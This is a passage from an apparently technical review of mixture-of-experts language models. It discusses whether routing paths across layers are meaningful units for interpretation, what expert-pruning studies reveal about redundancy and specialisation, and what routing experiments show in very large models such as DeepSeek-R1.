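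Gu and colleagues also trained models with 16.2 billion parameters, 28 layers and 64 experts per layer. PathMoE's shared routers did better than separate routers on 10 of 12 benchmarks and raised the average score from 48.4% to 50.3%. Both models were trained without a load-balancing loss. This may have favoured PathMoE, because separate routers trained less smoothly without one in the small models. Gu and colleagues analysed paths only in the small models, so these results don't show whether paths remain meaningful in larger ones.

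### Paths that group words by function

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* makes the main case for labelling paths in existing models. It follows 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same colon token took visibly different routes in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times.

The paper also groups about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their exact path through the top-ranked experts in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and a Chinese word for blood lipids.

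These groups are examples, and the numerical test used clusters instead of exact paths. It sorted the hidden states in each layer into 32 clusters, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every one of the nine layers. When the clustering used only the part of the hidden state that affects routing, ten tokens from a typical group included 4.3 distinct tokens. The figure was 1.1 for the part that doesn't affect routing and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. This supports the claim that routers use information that groups different words by function.

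An automated scorer judged at least 95% of the token groups interpretable in all three cases. This is weak evidence that the path itself makes a group interpretable, because requiring tokens to match in their routing across nine consecutive layers may produce groups so narrow that almost any of them looks coherent. A fair comparison with single experts would use groups of similar size.

### Correlated choices can have a shared cause

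If every layer used pure token-level routing, one layer's choice would predict the next layer's very well, even if no expert influenced later routing, because the token itself would cause both choices. A path could identify a word's part of speech for the same reason.

Measurements of how well one layer predicts another need careful reading. *Beyond the Previous Layer* (Li, Tahara and Sei, 2026) predicts router scores from the experts selected in earlier layers and reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the prediction explains.

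| Model and target layer | Previous layer only | Previous four layers | All layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 (11 layers) |
| JetMoE, layer 12 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 (8 layers) |
| JetMoE, layer 20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.35 (8 layers) |

Older routing choices added information that the latest choice did not contain, particularly in JetMoE, a model with eight experts per layer. Early routing could have lasting effects, or the older choices could equally just add detail about a token's identity and context. Each choice reduces the hidden state to a short list of experts, so a longer history recovers more of the information that any single list omits. Li and colleagues make no causal claim. They also tried using the history to choose better experts in OLMoE, but found no reliable improvement.

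In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) studied four models. They isolated the part of the hidden state that affects each router and rotated these parts into a common set of coordinates. A single linear rule for moving from one layer to the next then explained 39% to 71% of the variation, which was 79% to 90% of what separate rules for each pair of layers explained.

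In OLMoE, the rule correctly predicted about 70% of the experts, or between five and six of the eight. The rule uses the state that enters a layer's router, before that layer's experts have run, so most of the next layer's selection can be predicted without the current experts' output. *MoE-CORE* (2026) describes a system that saves time by applying the next layer's router to the current hidden state and starting to load the likely experts early.

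Experts and attention could account for the remaining 30%. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* concludes that experts take the part of the hidden state that has no effect on the current router and transform it into the next layer's routing signal. In the paper's six models, this part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time, while the part that determines the current layer's top expert did so only about 35% of the time. But 35% is still well above the 1% to 3% expected by chance, and the more predictive part has many more dimensions from which to predict. The result shows which part of the hidden state holds more information about the next choice, but it would take an experiment to show that experts put that information there.

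### Groups of experts and a loss meant to connect layers

If exact paths are too numerous, looser groups of experts may be more useful. *Specialization through Collaboration* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for experts in different layers that are often active on the same input. It used dictionary learning, which describes many activity patterns as combinations of a smaller set of recurring ones. The recurring patterns formed nested groups of experts that corresponded to functions such as mathematical reasoning and syntax processing. The paper then used these groups to decide which experts to keep, removing up to half of a model's experts and doing 2.5% better than earlier compression methods.

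Tang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from experts acting jointly across layers. Their groups of co-activated experts seem to capture something useful about which experts matter together. However, experts that each respond to algebra independently would also form an algebra group, so co-activation doesn't show that any of them depends on the others.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the links between layers during training. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, first observed that a model with 0.4 billion parameters formed such links without help. Early in training, the expert active in layer 7 already indicated which expert would be active in layer 8. They then added a "coupling loss", which for each token is

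$$R = -\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e}\sum_{\nu \in T_e} s^{(\ell)}_e\, s^{(\ell+1)}_\nu$$

Here $s^{(\ell)}_e$ is the token's routing probability for expert $e$ in layer $\ell$, and $T_e$ contains the $k$ experts in the next layer with the highest products. Training lowers $R$, which raises these products.

As printed, the formula does not actually connect the layers. For any one token, the highest products always come from the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities in the next layer, whichever expert $e$ they are paired with. Since the probabilities in layer $\ell$ sum to one, the loss simplifies to

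$$R = -\sum_{\ell}\ \sum_{\nu \in \text{top } k} s^{(\ell+1)}_\nu$$

This pushes each router after the first to concentrate its probability on a few experts, but it contains no term for particular pairs. If links between layers become clearer, it is probably because decisive choices are easier to predict from one another.

Adding the loss made experts that were active on the same token less alike, which is what Hu and colleagues mean by specialisation. They explain this with a proof that specialisation in one layer passes to the next. The proof assumes that the router rows of different experts are nearly perpendicular, but Ahrac and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between such rows in a model trained with a balancing loss.

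Most of the performance results come from training with both the coupling loss and a second loss that directly penalises similar experts. Together, the two losses lowered perplexity from 9.68 to 9.48 in the largest ordinary MoE model that Hu and colleagues trained from scratch. After further training, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 95.7% on a set of programming problems with both losses and 92.1% without them, a difference of six problems. These results don't measure whether the experts became easier for a person to describe.

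### Forcing tokens onto a different path

Causal tests have to change the routing, as Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did with Qwen3-30B-A3B in *What MoE Routing Controls*. They chose words that express a concept, found the expert that the router most often ranked first for those words in each layer, and treated these experts as the concept's path. To push other tokens onto this path, they added 8 to the router score of the path's expert in each of 16 middle layers. The router still chose the other seven experts.

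They first repeated the colon example, this time steering 32 layers. When they moved colons from Python type annotations onto the path for clock times, the model wrote digits instead of types. Digits made up 79% of the characters, compared with 9% without steering and 2% on a random path.

Paths for topics had a much smaller effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a path for religion from Chinese words and applied it to neutral English prompts. This raised the probability of English religious words to about seven times its value on a random path, but that was still only 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. The path for money also had an effect and the path for law had a weak one, but the paths for medicine, food, travel and three other concepts had no reliable effect.

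Steering's effect on religion depended on many layers. Steering only the few experts that Chinese and English religious words share raised the probability two to four times, compared with 17 to 28 times for steering the whole middle band of layers. Removing one expert that the model had selected without steering caused no reliable loss specific to the concept, perhaps because other experts compensated. These results support treating a function as spread across several layers.

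But the forced path differs from any routing the model produces without steering. The top-ranked expert normally has about 42% of the routing weight in its layer, and steering raised this to about 96%. At the normal weight, forcing the religion experts raised the probability of religious words to 3.5 times its unsteered level. When the forced experts had only an equal share of the weight, one-eighth, the effect disappeared. The path is also only a summary of how religious words are routed. These words went to the same expert in any one layer about 47% of the time, so very few of them can have followed the whole path.

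The result carried over poorly to other models. Compared with a random path, the religion path made religious words 3.2 times as likely in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE, and only 0.2 times as likely in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These models weight their experts differently, so the same intervention isn't equally strong in each.

*RouteVerify* (2026) replaced the routing a model used while judging a step of reasoning with routing from another step. In all nine models tested, replacing it in every layer changed the judgement more than replacing it in one layer. But the effect did not depend on taking the routing from the matching step, so it doesn't show that a particular path has a particular meaning.

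### The missing measurement

Steering a whole path can't show whether one choice leads to another, because the experimenter sets all of them. The direct test would change the selection in one layer, let the rest of the model run normally, and count how many later selections change. Several studies come close but hold something fixed or measure something else:

- *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) disrupts routing in one layer at a time in models with 15 billion parameters. The damage varies a lot between layers, but the study measures perplexity and not later routing.
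- *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) adds a memory that carries routing information from layer to layer. Weakening it shows how much a router uses the memory, but the test doesn't carry the changed selection into later layers.
- *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the same model under different conditions. It finds that the components active on every token limit the spread of differences, mainly by keeping routing consistent.

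The last result suggests that depth may be less of a problem for interpretability than the toy example implies. Attention, shared experts and the residual stream carry most of a token's information forward whichever experts the router selects, so swapping one of eight experts might leave most later routing choices unchanged. The swap would probably have the largest effect on tokens whose router scores are nearly tied.

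### Tracing single facts and predictions

Another approach traces one prediction back to the components responsible for it. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, gave models factual statements to complete, such as where a road is located. They added noise to the subject's name, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Then they restored the original output of one MoE layer, or of one expert, and measured how much of the preference came back.

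Lu and colleagues found that restoring layer 44 had the largest effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and that expert 69 in that layer accounted for 51% of the effect over 128 new facts. Restoring the expert with the output from a different fact did not help. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse than the other active expert in its layer, and only the pair chosen by the router stood out from other pairs. So a single expert can make a specific contribution in one model, while a combination of experts is the better unit of analysis in another. They kept the routing fixed and intervened only at the final token, so their figures exclude any effect on later routing.

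In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) traced whole circuits through Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 128 routed experts and a shared expert in each of 30 layers. They estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's prediction on 23 short prompts, then added up the influence by expert. The top two experts accounted for more than half of the routed experts' influence in a layer, although eight were active on each token. The researchers also inspected a few circuits in other models by hand and found that the leading expert's neurons had similar themes.

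These circuits are much sparser than the list of selected experts, which may make paths easier to label. But in most layers the shared expert had more influence than all routed experts combined, so a path that lists only routed experts would omit the most important component. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this work preliminary and note that the tracing method might understate the role of routed experts.

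### Is the path a better unit than the expert?

Paths separate uses that a single expert mixes together, as the colon example shows. Steering a path can change a model's output even when removing one expert has no noticeable effect. The path is more informative than a single expert for explaining why a model treated a particular token as it did.

A token's path through the experts is a poor unit for cataloguing the whole model. Gu and colleagues' small model has 384 experts, but a sample of 7 million tokens took more than 6 million different paths through it. If each path had a label, most labels would describe a single token, and nobody could check them against a second example. Removal tests are difficult too, because removing the experts on one path removes parts of many others.

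The list of paths is long largely because only exact matches count as the same path. Two tokens that use the same expert in 23 of 24 layers count as following different paths. Merging similar paths, or labelling groups like those of Tang and colleagues, would shorten the list, but researchers would have to decide how similar paths must be to be grouped together.

Another compromise is to use shorter paths, such as labeling each expert together with the top-ranked expert in the previous layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B this gives up to 770,048 pairs instead of 6,144 experts, though many pairs would be rare if routing in the two layers is strongly linked. How useful the extra labels are depends on how much better they predict what an expert contributes to the output, which none of these studies measures.

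## How many experts do the same job?

Athmaram and colleagues removed an expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B had selected for religious words and saw no reliable loss specific to religion, perhaps because other experts took over its work. If so, removing the expert can't confirm a label such as "handles religious words", because the model performs as well as before. The label would also be incomplete, because other experts share the ability, and anyone who wanted to study or delete it would have to find them all.

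Most of the evidence comes from researchers who prune MoE models, which means deleting whole experts to save memory. They tend to call any expert that a model can lose "redundant". Strictly, an expert is redundant only if other experts do the same work on every kind of text. The researchers' usage also includes specialised experts, which are unnecessary only outside their subjects and so may be easy to label.

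Suppose a layer has four experts. A works only on code, B works only on law, and C and D are identical and handle grammar for both. The table shows how many points a model might lose on each task.

| Experts removed | Loss on code | Loss on law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 40 | 40 |
| B and C | 0 | 40 |

Removing B and C, half the experts in the layer, does not reduce performance on code. A researcher who tested only code might conclude that both were redundant, but the law test would show that B is not. Removing C and D together shows that they are duplicates rather than idle.

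### What pruning methods measure

Researchers choose which experts to delete by running a sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and scoring each expert. After the deletion, the router chooses from the experts that remain. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) introduced one of the leading scores in *REAP the Experts*:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

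$X_i$ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, so the score is the average size of the expert's contribution when it is active. Lasby and colleagues reported almost no loss in code generation after removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

REAP's score does not compare experts with each other, though. If two experts with large outputs were exact duplicates, REAP would give both high scores and keep them. Its success therefore shows that large models have many experts that contribute little on the calibration text, but not that these experts duplicate others.

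### Half the experts, one subject

Jha (*Half the Experts, All the Code*, 2026) used REAP to remove half of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Code and programming dialogues made up 70% of the calibration text. The pruned model solved 89.6% of the Python exercises in HumanEval+, and the original solved 89.0%. On MBPP+, a broader set, the pruned model's score was 4.5 points lower, a statistically significant drop. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B also lost half its experts with no detectable loss on either set, but only when Jha ranked experts by the total routing weight they received. With REAP, Gemma's HumanEval+ score fell by 16.5 points.

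The deleted experts seemed to matter for other kinds of text. In the pruned Qwen model, perplexity rose by 131% on general chat, compared with 2% on code. Jha concludes that half the experts had supported abilities that coding doesn't use, which would make them specialised rather than redundant.

But Jha also warns against judging pruned models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token when all the preceding text is correct. Deleting a random half of Qwen3.6's experts improved perplexity on code from 5.38 to 4.82, but the pruned model solved only 31.1% of HumanEval+. When it generated its own text, its mistakes became part of the text it continued from, and it fell into repetition. In Gemma, putting the same test text into the chat format raised perplexity 14-fold. The rise on general chat is therefore weak evidence of lost abilities, and Jha calls it a coarse proxy.

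Test scores from two other studies are better evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, and Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, both pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B with different calibration texts. The first two rows of the table come from *OMP-MoE*.

| Calibration text | Experts removed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 50% | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.1% | 53.1% |
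| Mathematics problems | 50% | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| School mathematics | 50% | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| School mathematics | 50% | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 90.0% | 51.6% |
| English web text | 25% | Exams in English (MMLU) | 80.2% | 76.3% |
| English web text | 25% | Exams in Chinese (C-Eval) | 86.2% | 68.2% |

The first pair of rows is the cleanest comparison because the test and the number of deleted experts are the same. Choosing the experts with mathematical text instead of Wikipedia articles left the score 37 points higher. The second pair is harder to interpret, because general damage to a model might show up first on more difficult problems. That is less of a concern for the last pair, since both tests are multiple-choice exams and the model initially did better on the Chinese one. Zhou and colleagues found that the choice of text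 mattered in a similar way when they removed neurons, and other researchers have pruned DeepSeek-R1 by subject.

A large share of what pruning studies call redundancy is therefore specialisation. This supports labelling groups of experts, but the experts that are easiest to label by subject may be among those a model can most easily do without. Jha kept only the half of Qwen3.6's experts that contributed most to code relative to general text. The resulting model solved only 20.1% of HumanEval+, fewer than after random deletion. This method had discarded experts that contribute heavily to all kinds of text, and Jha suggests that they handle shared work such as syntax and formatting.

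### Looking for real duplicates

Wang and colleagues tried to count how many distinct experts a layer contains. They calculated each expert's average output and stacked these averages into a matrix. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how far the averages extend along different perpendicular directions, and give an effective number of experts:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

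The effective number of experts is $N$ if all $N$ averages are perpendicular and equally long, and 1 if they all point the same way. Across several measures of this kind, the effective number was at most 63% to 65% of the actual number in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The measure also falls when some experts have larger outputs than others, so this result doesn't mean that a third of the experts are duplicates. For example, if four experts have perpendicular average outputs with lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives 2.3 experts instead of four, even though no two overlap. An average also leaves out how an expert's output varies from token to token, which is what a label should describe.

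Wang and colleagues then used similar calculations to choose experts that cover as many different outputs as possible. If duplicates were common, this should work much better than REAP, which ignores overlap. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts removed, their best method averaged 56.7% on general tests, compared with 55.9% for REAP. The gap was wider on mathematics, where their method averaged 60.9% and REAP 57.3%.

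Li and colleagues' method chooses which experts to keep one at a time, each time picking the one that, combined with those already kept, brings the layer's output closest to the original. It beat REAP by 5.2 points on general tests, but about half of that advantage came from removing more experts in some layers than in others. Experts do seem to overlap, but that probably isn't the main reason pruning works.

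The best evidence that experts can replace each other comes from a harsher test by Jha, who removed three-quarters of Qwen3.6's experts. When the intact model processed its own solutions to programming problems, the experts marked for deletion received 49% to 60% of the routing weight. Without them, the model still solved 78.7% of HumanEval+. The remaining experts must have taken over much of the removed experts' work, unless that work had made little difference in the first place.

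Jha also checked whether the pruned model tended to fail on problems where the intact model had relied most on the deleted experts. The share of routing weight that the intact model gave those experts differed by only one percentage point between the problems the pruned model failed and those it solved, and this difference could be due to chance. That result would be expected if many experts shared the work and no single expert were essential to a particular problem.

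### Would other experts have done as well?

Pruning deletes an expert for all tokens, while Yoon and colleagues changed the selection for one token at a time. Their finding that most alternative sets of experts work about as well applies to the 79% of tokens on which the model is confident whichever experts it uses. On another 7%, which they call fragile, the alternative sets gave the right token an average probability of 50% or less. For these fragile tokens, the router's choice gave the right token a probability of 40%, and the best of the 33 sets tested gave it 61%.

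Yoon and colleagues used the right answer to pick the best set of experts, and the router doesn't have that answer when it chooses. Still, the router did worse than chance: its choice was the best of 33 sets on only 0.8% of fragile tokens, while a random pick would be best on 3%. Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favor the better sets, and this changed the model's results on mathematics competitions.

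Experts are not interchangeable on fragile tokens, where results differ greatly between sets of experts. They appear interchangeable on confident tokens, but this may be because earlier layers have already determined the next token, so almost any set in the last layer would give the same prediction. Ruling this out would require testing the layer with no routed experts. Tests that check an expert's label by removing the expert should therefore focus on tokens where the choice of experts matters.

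*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) also lacks this control. It argues that one expert accounts for most of what the experts contribute to each token. The paper studies DeepSeekMoE, which activates six routed experts and two shared ones per token. It compares the hidden state after adding all six routed experts' outputs with the hidden state after adding only the output of the expert with the largest routing weight. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was as high as 0.95 in some layers.

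However, both hidden states include the residual stream, which can make very different outputs look alike. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1, 0), and all six experts together add (0, 1, 2). The two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.45, which rises to 0.98 when the residual stream is added to each.

Chaudhari and colleagues also found that perplexity rose by only 5% when the model used one routed expert instead of six. This result doesn't depend on the similarity measure, but Jha's warning about perplexity applies to it. If the result held up, researchers could explain most of what a layer does to a token by describing one expert, which would be encouraging for labels. It would not show that the other five experts duplicate the first, since they could do different work that matters little for that token.

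### Removing several experts at once

The damage from removing two experts can be greater than the sum of the damage from removing each. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, take this into account when they choose experts. Let $a_i = g_i\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$ be the size of expert $i$'s contribution to a token. Their estimate of the squared error from removing experts $i$ and $j$ is

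$$(a_i + a_j)^2 = a_i^2 + a_j^2 + 2a_i a_j$$

If two experts' contributions $a_i$ and $a_j$ are both 1, removing either expert gives a squared error of 1, but removing both gives $(a_i + a_j)^2 = a_i^2 + a_j^2 + 2a_i a_j = 4$. REAP corresponds to ignoring the last term, $2a_i a_j$. In GLM-4.5-Air, the average product $a_i a_j$ for a pair was 33% as large as the average $a_i^2$ for a single expert.

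Tseng and colleagues tested their method on three models with up to 122 billion parameters. When they removed half the experts, the method beat REAP in every test on long software tasks, by 2.8 points on average. Its advantage was smaller when they removed fewer experts, as the formula predicts.

They interpret the pair terms as a sign that experts cooperate. But the terms use only the sizes of the outputs, not their directions, so they are positive for any two experts that are ever active together, even if the outputs cancel out. Duplicates with similar router rows would tend to be active on the same tokens, so the method would avoid deleting both. The results show that it matters which experts are deleted together, but not whether those experts complement or duplicate each other.

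Experts that do the same job are a problem for anyone who tests labels by removing one expert at a time. Jha tried to measure the importance of individual experts in Qwen3.6 with 2,000 pairs of runs, switching off a random half of the experts in one run and the other half in the second. Jha then split the data in two and used each part to list the 64 most important experts in each layer. The two lists for a layer had 16.7 experts in common on average, compared with 16 expected by chance, so the effect of a single expert was too small to detect.

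A few experts are exceptions. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing just three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts made the model produce repetitive and uninformative text. These "super experts" occasionally write extremely large values into the hidden state. Later layers rely on those values to form attention sinks, where attention heads focus heavily on a few tokens, often including the first. Su and colleagues found the same super experts with every text they used, and these experts stayed the same after post-training.

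No other expert can replace a super expert, but its function doesn't correspond to a human concept. It would pass the uniqueness test for a concept-aligned expert but fail the removal test, because removing it harms almost everything the model does.

Super experts also make random deletion a poor measure of redundancy. If a model has three of them, deleting half of its experts at random will spare all three only about one time in eight. And even if every expert had one exact copy, deleting half at random would remove both members of about a quarter of the pairs. Jha's randomly pruned models could therefore have collapsed even if many of their experts were redundant.

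### Does redundancy grow with size?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *MoNE* that larger models have more redundant experts. They measured how many experts each of five models could lose before its average score on nine tests fell by more than about one point. The two larger models could lose 24% and 25% of their experts, and the three smaller ones could lose 16% to 20%.

Their method replaces each removed expert with a fixed vector, the expert's average output, so it favours removing experts whose output hardly varies. They also tested an older method that deletes the experts with the lowest routing scores without replacing them. The last two columns show how many points each model lost with 25% of its experts removed.

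| Model | Total parameters | Most removed within about one point | Loss at 25%, replaced by average | Loss at 25%, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B | 16% | 5.6 | 16.6 |
| Moonlight | 16B | 16% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 20% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 24% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57B | 25% | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The smallest model clearly loses the most, but the evidence for the rest of the trend is weak. At 25%, DeepSeek-V2-Lite loses about as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is nearly twice its size. Moonlight has the same architecture and size as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, yet it loses more than twice as much. The limits are also imprecise. Qwen3 loses only 0.15 points at 24% but 1.07 points at 25%, although the two settings differ by only one or two experts per layer. Qwen2 loses only 0.14 points at 25%, so it could probably lose more experts.

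Both larger models come from Alibaba's Qwen team, so their training may matter more than their size. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the developers initialised the experts in Qwen2-57B-A14B from a trained dense model, which could have left them more alike. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has twice as many routed experts per layer as the three smaller models.

Li and colleagues tested two more closely matched models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which belong to the same family and both have 128 experts per layer and activate eight. The table shows each model's average score on eight tests before and after removing half its experts, using either Li and colleagues' method or an earlier one called DiEP.

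| Model | Intact | Half removed, OMP-MoE | Half removed, DiEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.2% | 64.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 73.3% | 68.5% | 66.0% |

With the better method, the larger model lost slightly more than the smaller one (4.8 points compared with 3.9). The difference comes entirely from one small test of whether one sentence follows from another. Without that test, both models lost 3.6 points. With DiEP, the larger model lost far less than the smaller one. The larger model may have more experts that can replace each other, which would make a poor choice of experts less harmful. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and the larger one also has more layers and wider hidden states.

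Across model families, size does not reliably predict how much performance a model loses when experts are removed. After Li and colleagues removed half of each model's experts, Mixtral lost 10% of its average score, while the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 6%. The still smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost 20%, and gpt-oss-20b lost 10%.

Yoon and colleagues' results follow model size in one respect. The share of confident tokens, on which the choice of experts hardly matters, rose from 53% in OLMoE to 67% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 72% in gpt-oss-20b and 79% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, each model processed its own correct solutions, and a stronger model is likely to be more confident about the next token for reasons unrelated to its experts. Researchers could test more directly whether size affects how many experts do the same job by identifying the same function in models of several sizes and counting how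 many experts they have to remove together before it disappears.

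## What has been found in models of hundreds of billions of parameters?

Few researchers have examined experts in the largest models. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason at length before answering, has 671 billion parameters. OLMoE fits on one data-centre graphics processor, but Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, or 32 such processors.

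Most of the direct evidence comes from three 2025 studies of R1, which also cover a few other large models. None of them labels experts one at a time the way Lasy and colleagues did in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. All three studies predate the largest open models of 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

### One word with two meanings

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing changes when the same word is used with a different meaning. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same sense in some pairs, such as "carry" in two sentences about camping gear, and a different sense in others, as when the second sentence is "sound carries well over water". For each of six models, they counted how many experts processed both occurrences of the word.

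The raw counts aren't comparable between models. If a router picked $k$ of $N$ experts at random for each token, two tokens would share $k^2/N$ experts on average, which is 0.25 of eight in R1 and 0.5 of two in Mixtral. Olson and colleagues therefore corrected the number of shared experts, $o$, for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

A score of 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets. Suppose two tokens share half of their experts in both models:

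$$\text{R1: } \frac{4 - 0.25}{8 - 0.25} = 0.48 \qquad \text{Mixtral: } \frac{1 - 0.5}{2 - 0.5} = 0.33$$

The same raw overlap counts for more in R1 because it is less likely to occur by chance. As in Hayashi and colleagues' comparison, a few heavily used experts would inflate every score, but for both kinds of pair.

In all six models, two occurrences of a word shared more experts when the word had the same sense in both. The difference was statistically significant in each model and was generally largest in the middle layers.

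The difference in overlap between matching and differing senses was also small. Olson and colleagues' chart of the differences has an axis marked up to 0.06, which in R1 is less than half an expert out of eight (0.06 × 7.75 ≈ 0.47). The overlap scores lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.8 in the two DeepSeek models, depending on the layer. For R1, that means about three to six shared experts, whether or not the senses match. Most of the overlap therefore remains when the meaning changes, which is similar to what Hayashi and colleagues found for repeated tokens in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

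The prompt probably inflated the overlap. Olson and colleagues asked each model to define the target word in its context and wrote the start of the reply themselves, ending with the word. They seem to have recorded the routing at that last occurrence. Unlike in the "apple" and "bank" examples, the words just before the target are always the same, so they can't explain a difference in routing. Information about the sense has to come from the earlier sentence, through attention. But the identical wording also makes the hidden states more alike, and asking for a definition may make a model work out the sense more fully than it would in ordinary text.

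Topic is a harder explanation to rule out, because sentences that use a word in the same sense are often about the same topic. In the paper's example, both matching sentences contain "your camping gear". A router that responded only to topic would give the same result.

A second test avoids this problem by changing one word and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. In "My last show was glorious!", Olson and colleagues replaced "glorious" with either "splendid", which means nearly the same, or "notable", which doesn't. All six models routed the near-synonym more like the original word than the other replacement. Topic can't explain this, but token-level routing could, because similar words tend to have similar vectors from the first layer on. OpenMoE's routing depended little on context, for example, yet it sent "can", "will" and "would" to the same expert.

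Each test makes up for the other's main weakness, so together they are reasonable evidence that meaning has some influence on routing in R1. They don't show what any particular expert does.

### Does the effect grow with size?

In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Olson and colleagues compared R1 only with two Mixtral models and claimed in the title that semantic specialisation "appears with scale". By May, they had added three more models and dropped that claim from the title. They published the paper in conference proceedings that November under the newer title.

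The text still describes a trend with size, but in softer terms, stating that larger models "generally" show a stronger effect. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is an exception because its effect is strong for its size. The old title was wrong because DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the added models, already shows a significant effect with only 16 billion parameters. At most, the effect gets stronger in larger models.

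| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7B | 64 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7B | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141B | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 128 | 1 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 256 | 8 | 0.25 |

The two largest models also have the most experts, which alone could widen the gap. A router with 256 experts divides the space of hidden states more finely than one with eight, so a small shift in meaning is more likely to change the selection. The formula doesn't correct for this effect, although it does correct for chance. Results for the Llama models are also noisy because each token is routed to only one expert, so each pair shares either everything or nothing.

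Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they had few public models to choose from and can't separate the effects of different architectures. They add that training, including the reinforcement learning used for models like R1, may also influence routing, and that developers document it poorly. They also prompted reasoning models differently, starting the reply with "Okay, so I need to figure out the meaning of the word". Running the same test on DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's architecture but lacks its reasoning training, would at least show how much that training contributes.

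### Experts and patterns of reasoning

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Olson and colleagues looked for experts connected with particular patterns in that reasoning, such as doubting an earlier step. They ran R1 for 100 steps in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated environment where an agent has to do experiments. The task was to work out how a property of some crystals determines their resonance frequency, then use this to start a reactor. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 200,000 hidden states taken just before the router in layer 7.

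One feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and "attempt". Olson and colleagues listed the five experts that the router chose most often for each of ten tokens with this feature. Experts 133 and 136 each appear in eight of the ten lists. They conclude that experts specialise by thought process and even "control the presence of high level reasoning".

The paper's other lists cast doubt on most of this. Expert 136 also appears in all ten lists for an unrelated feature, which is active on "UUID" (a kind of identification code) and "formatted", so it may just be used often on this text. Experts 81 and 89 are common in the "Wait" lists, but they also appear in every list for a feature active on "hypothesis". Only expert 133 is common in the "Wait" lists and absent from the lists for both other features.

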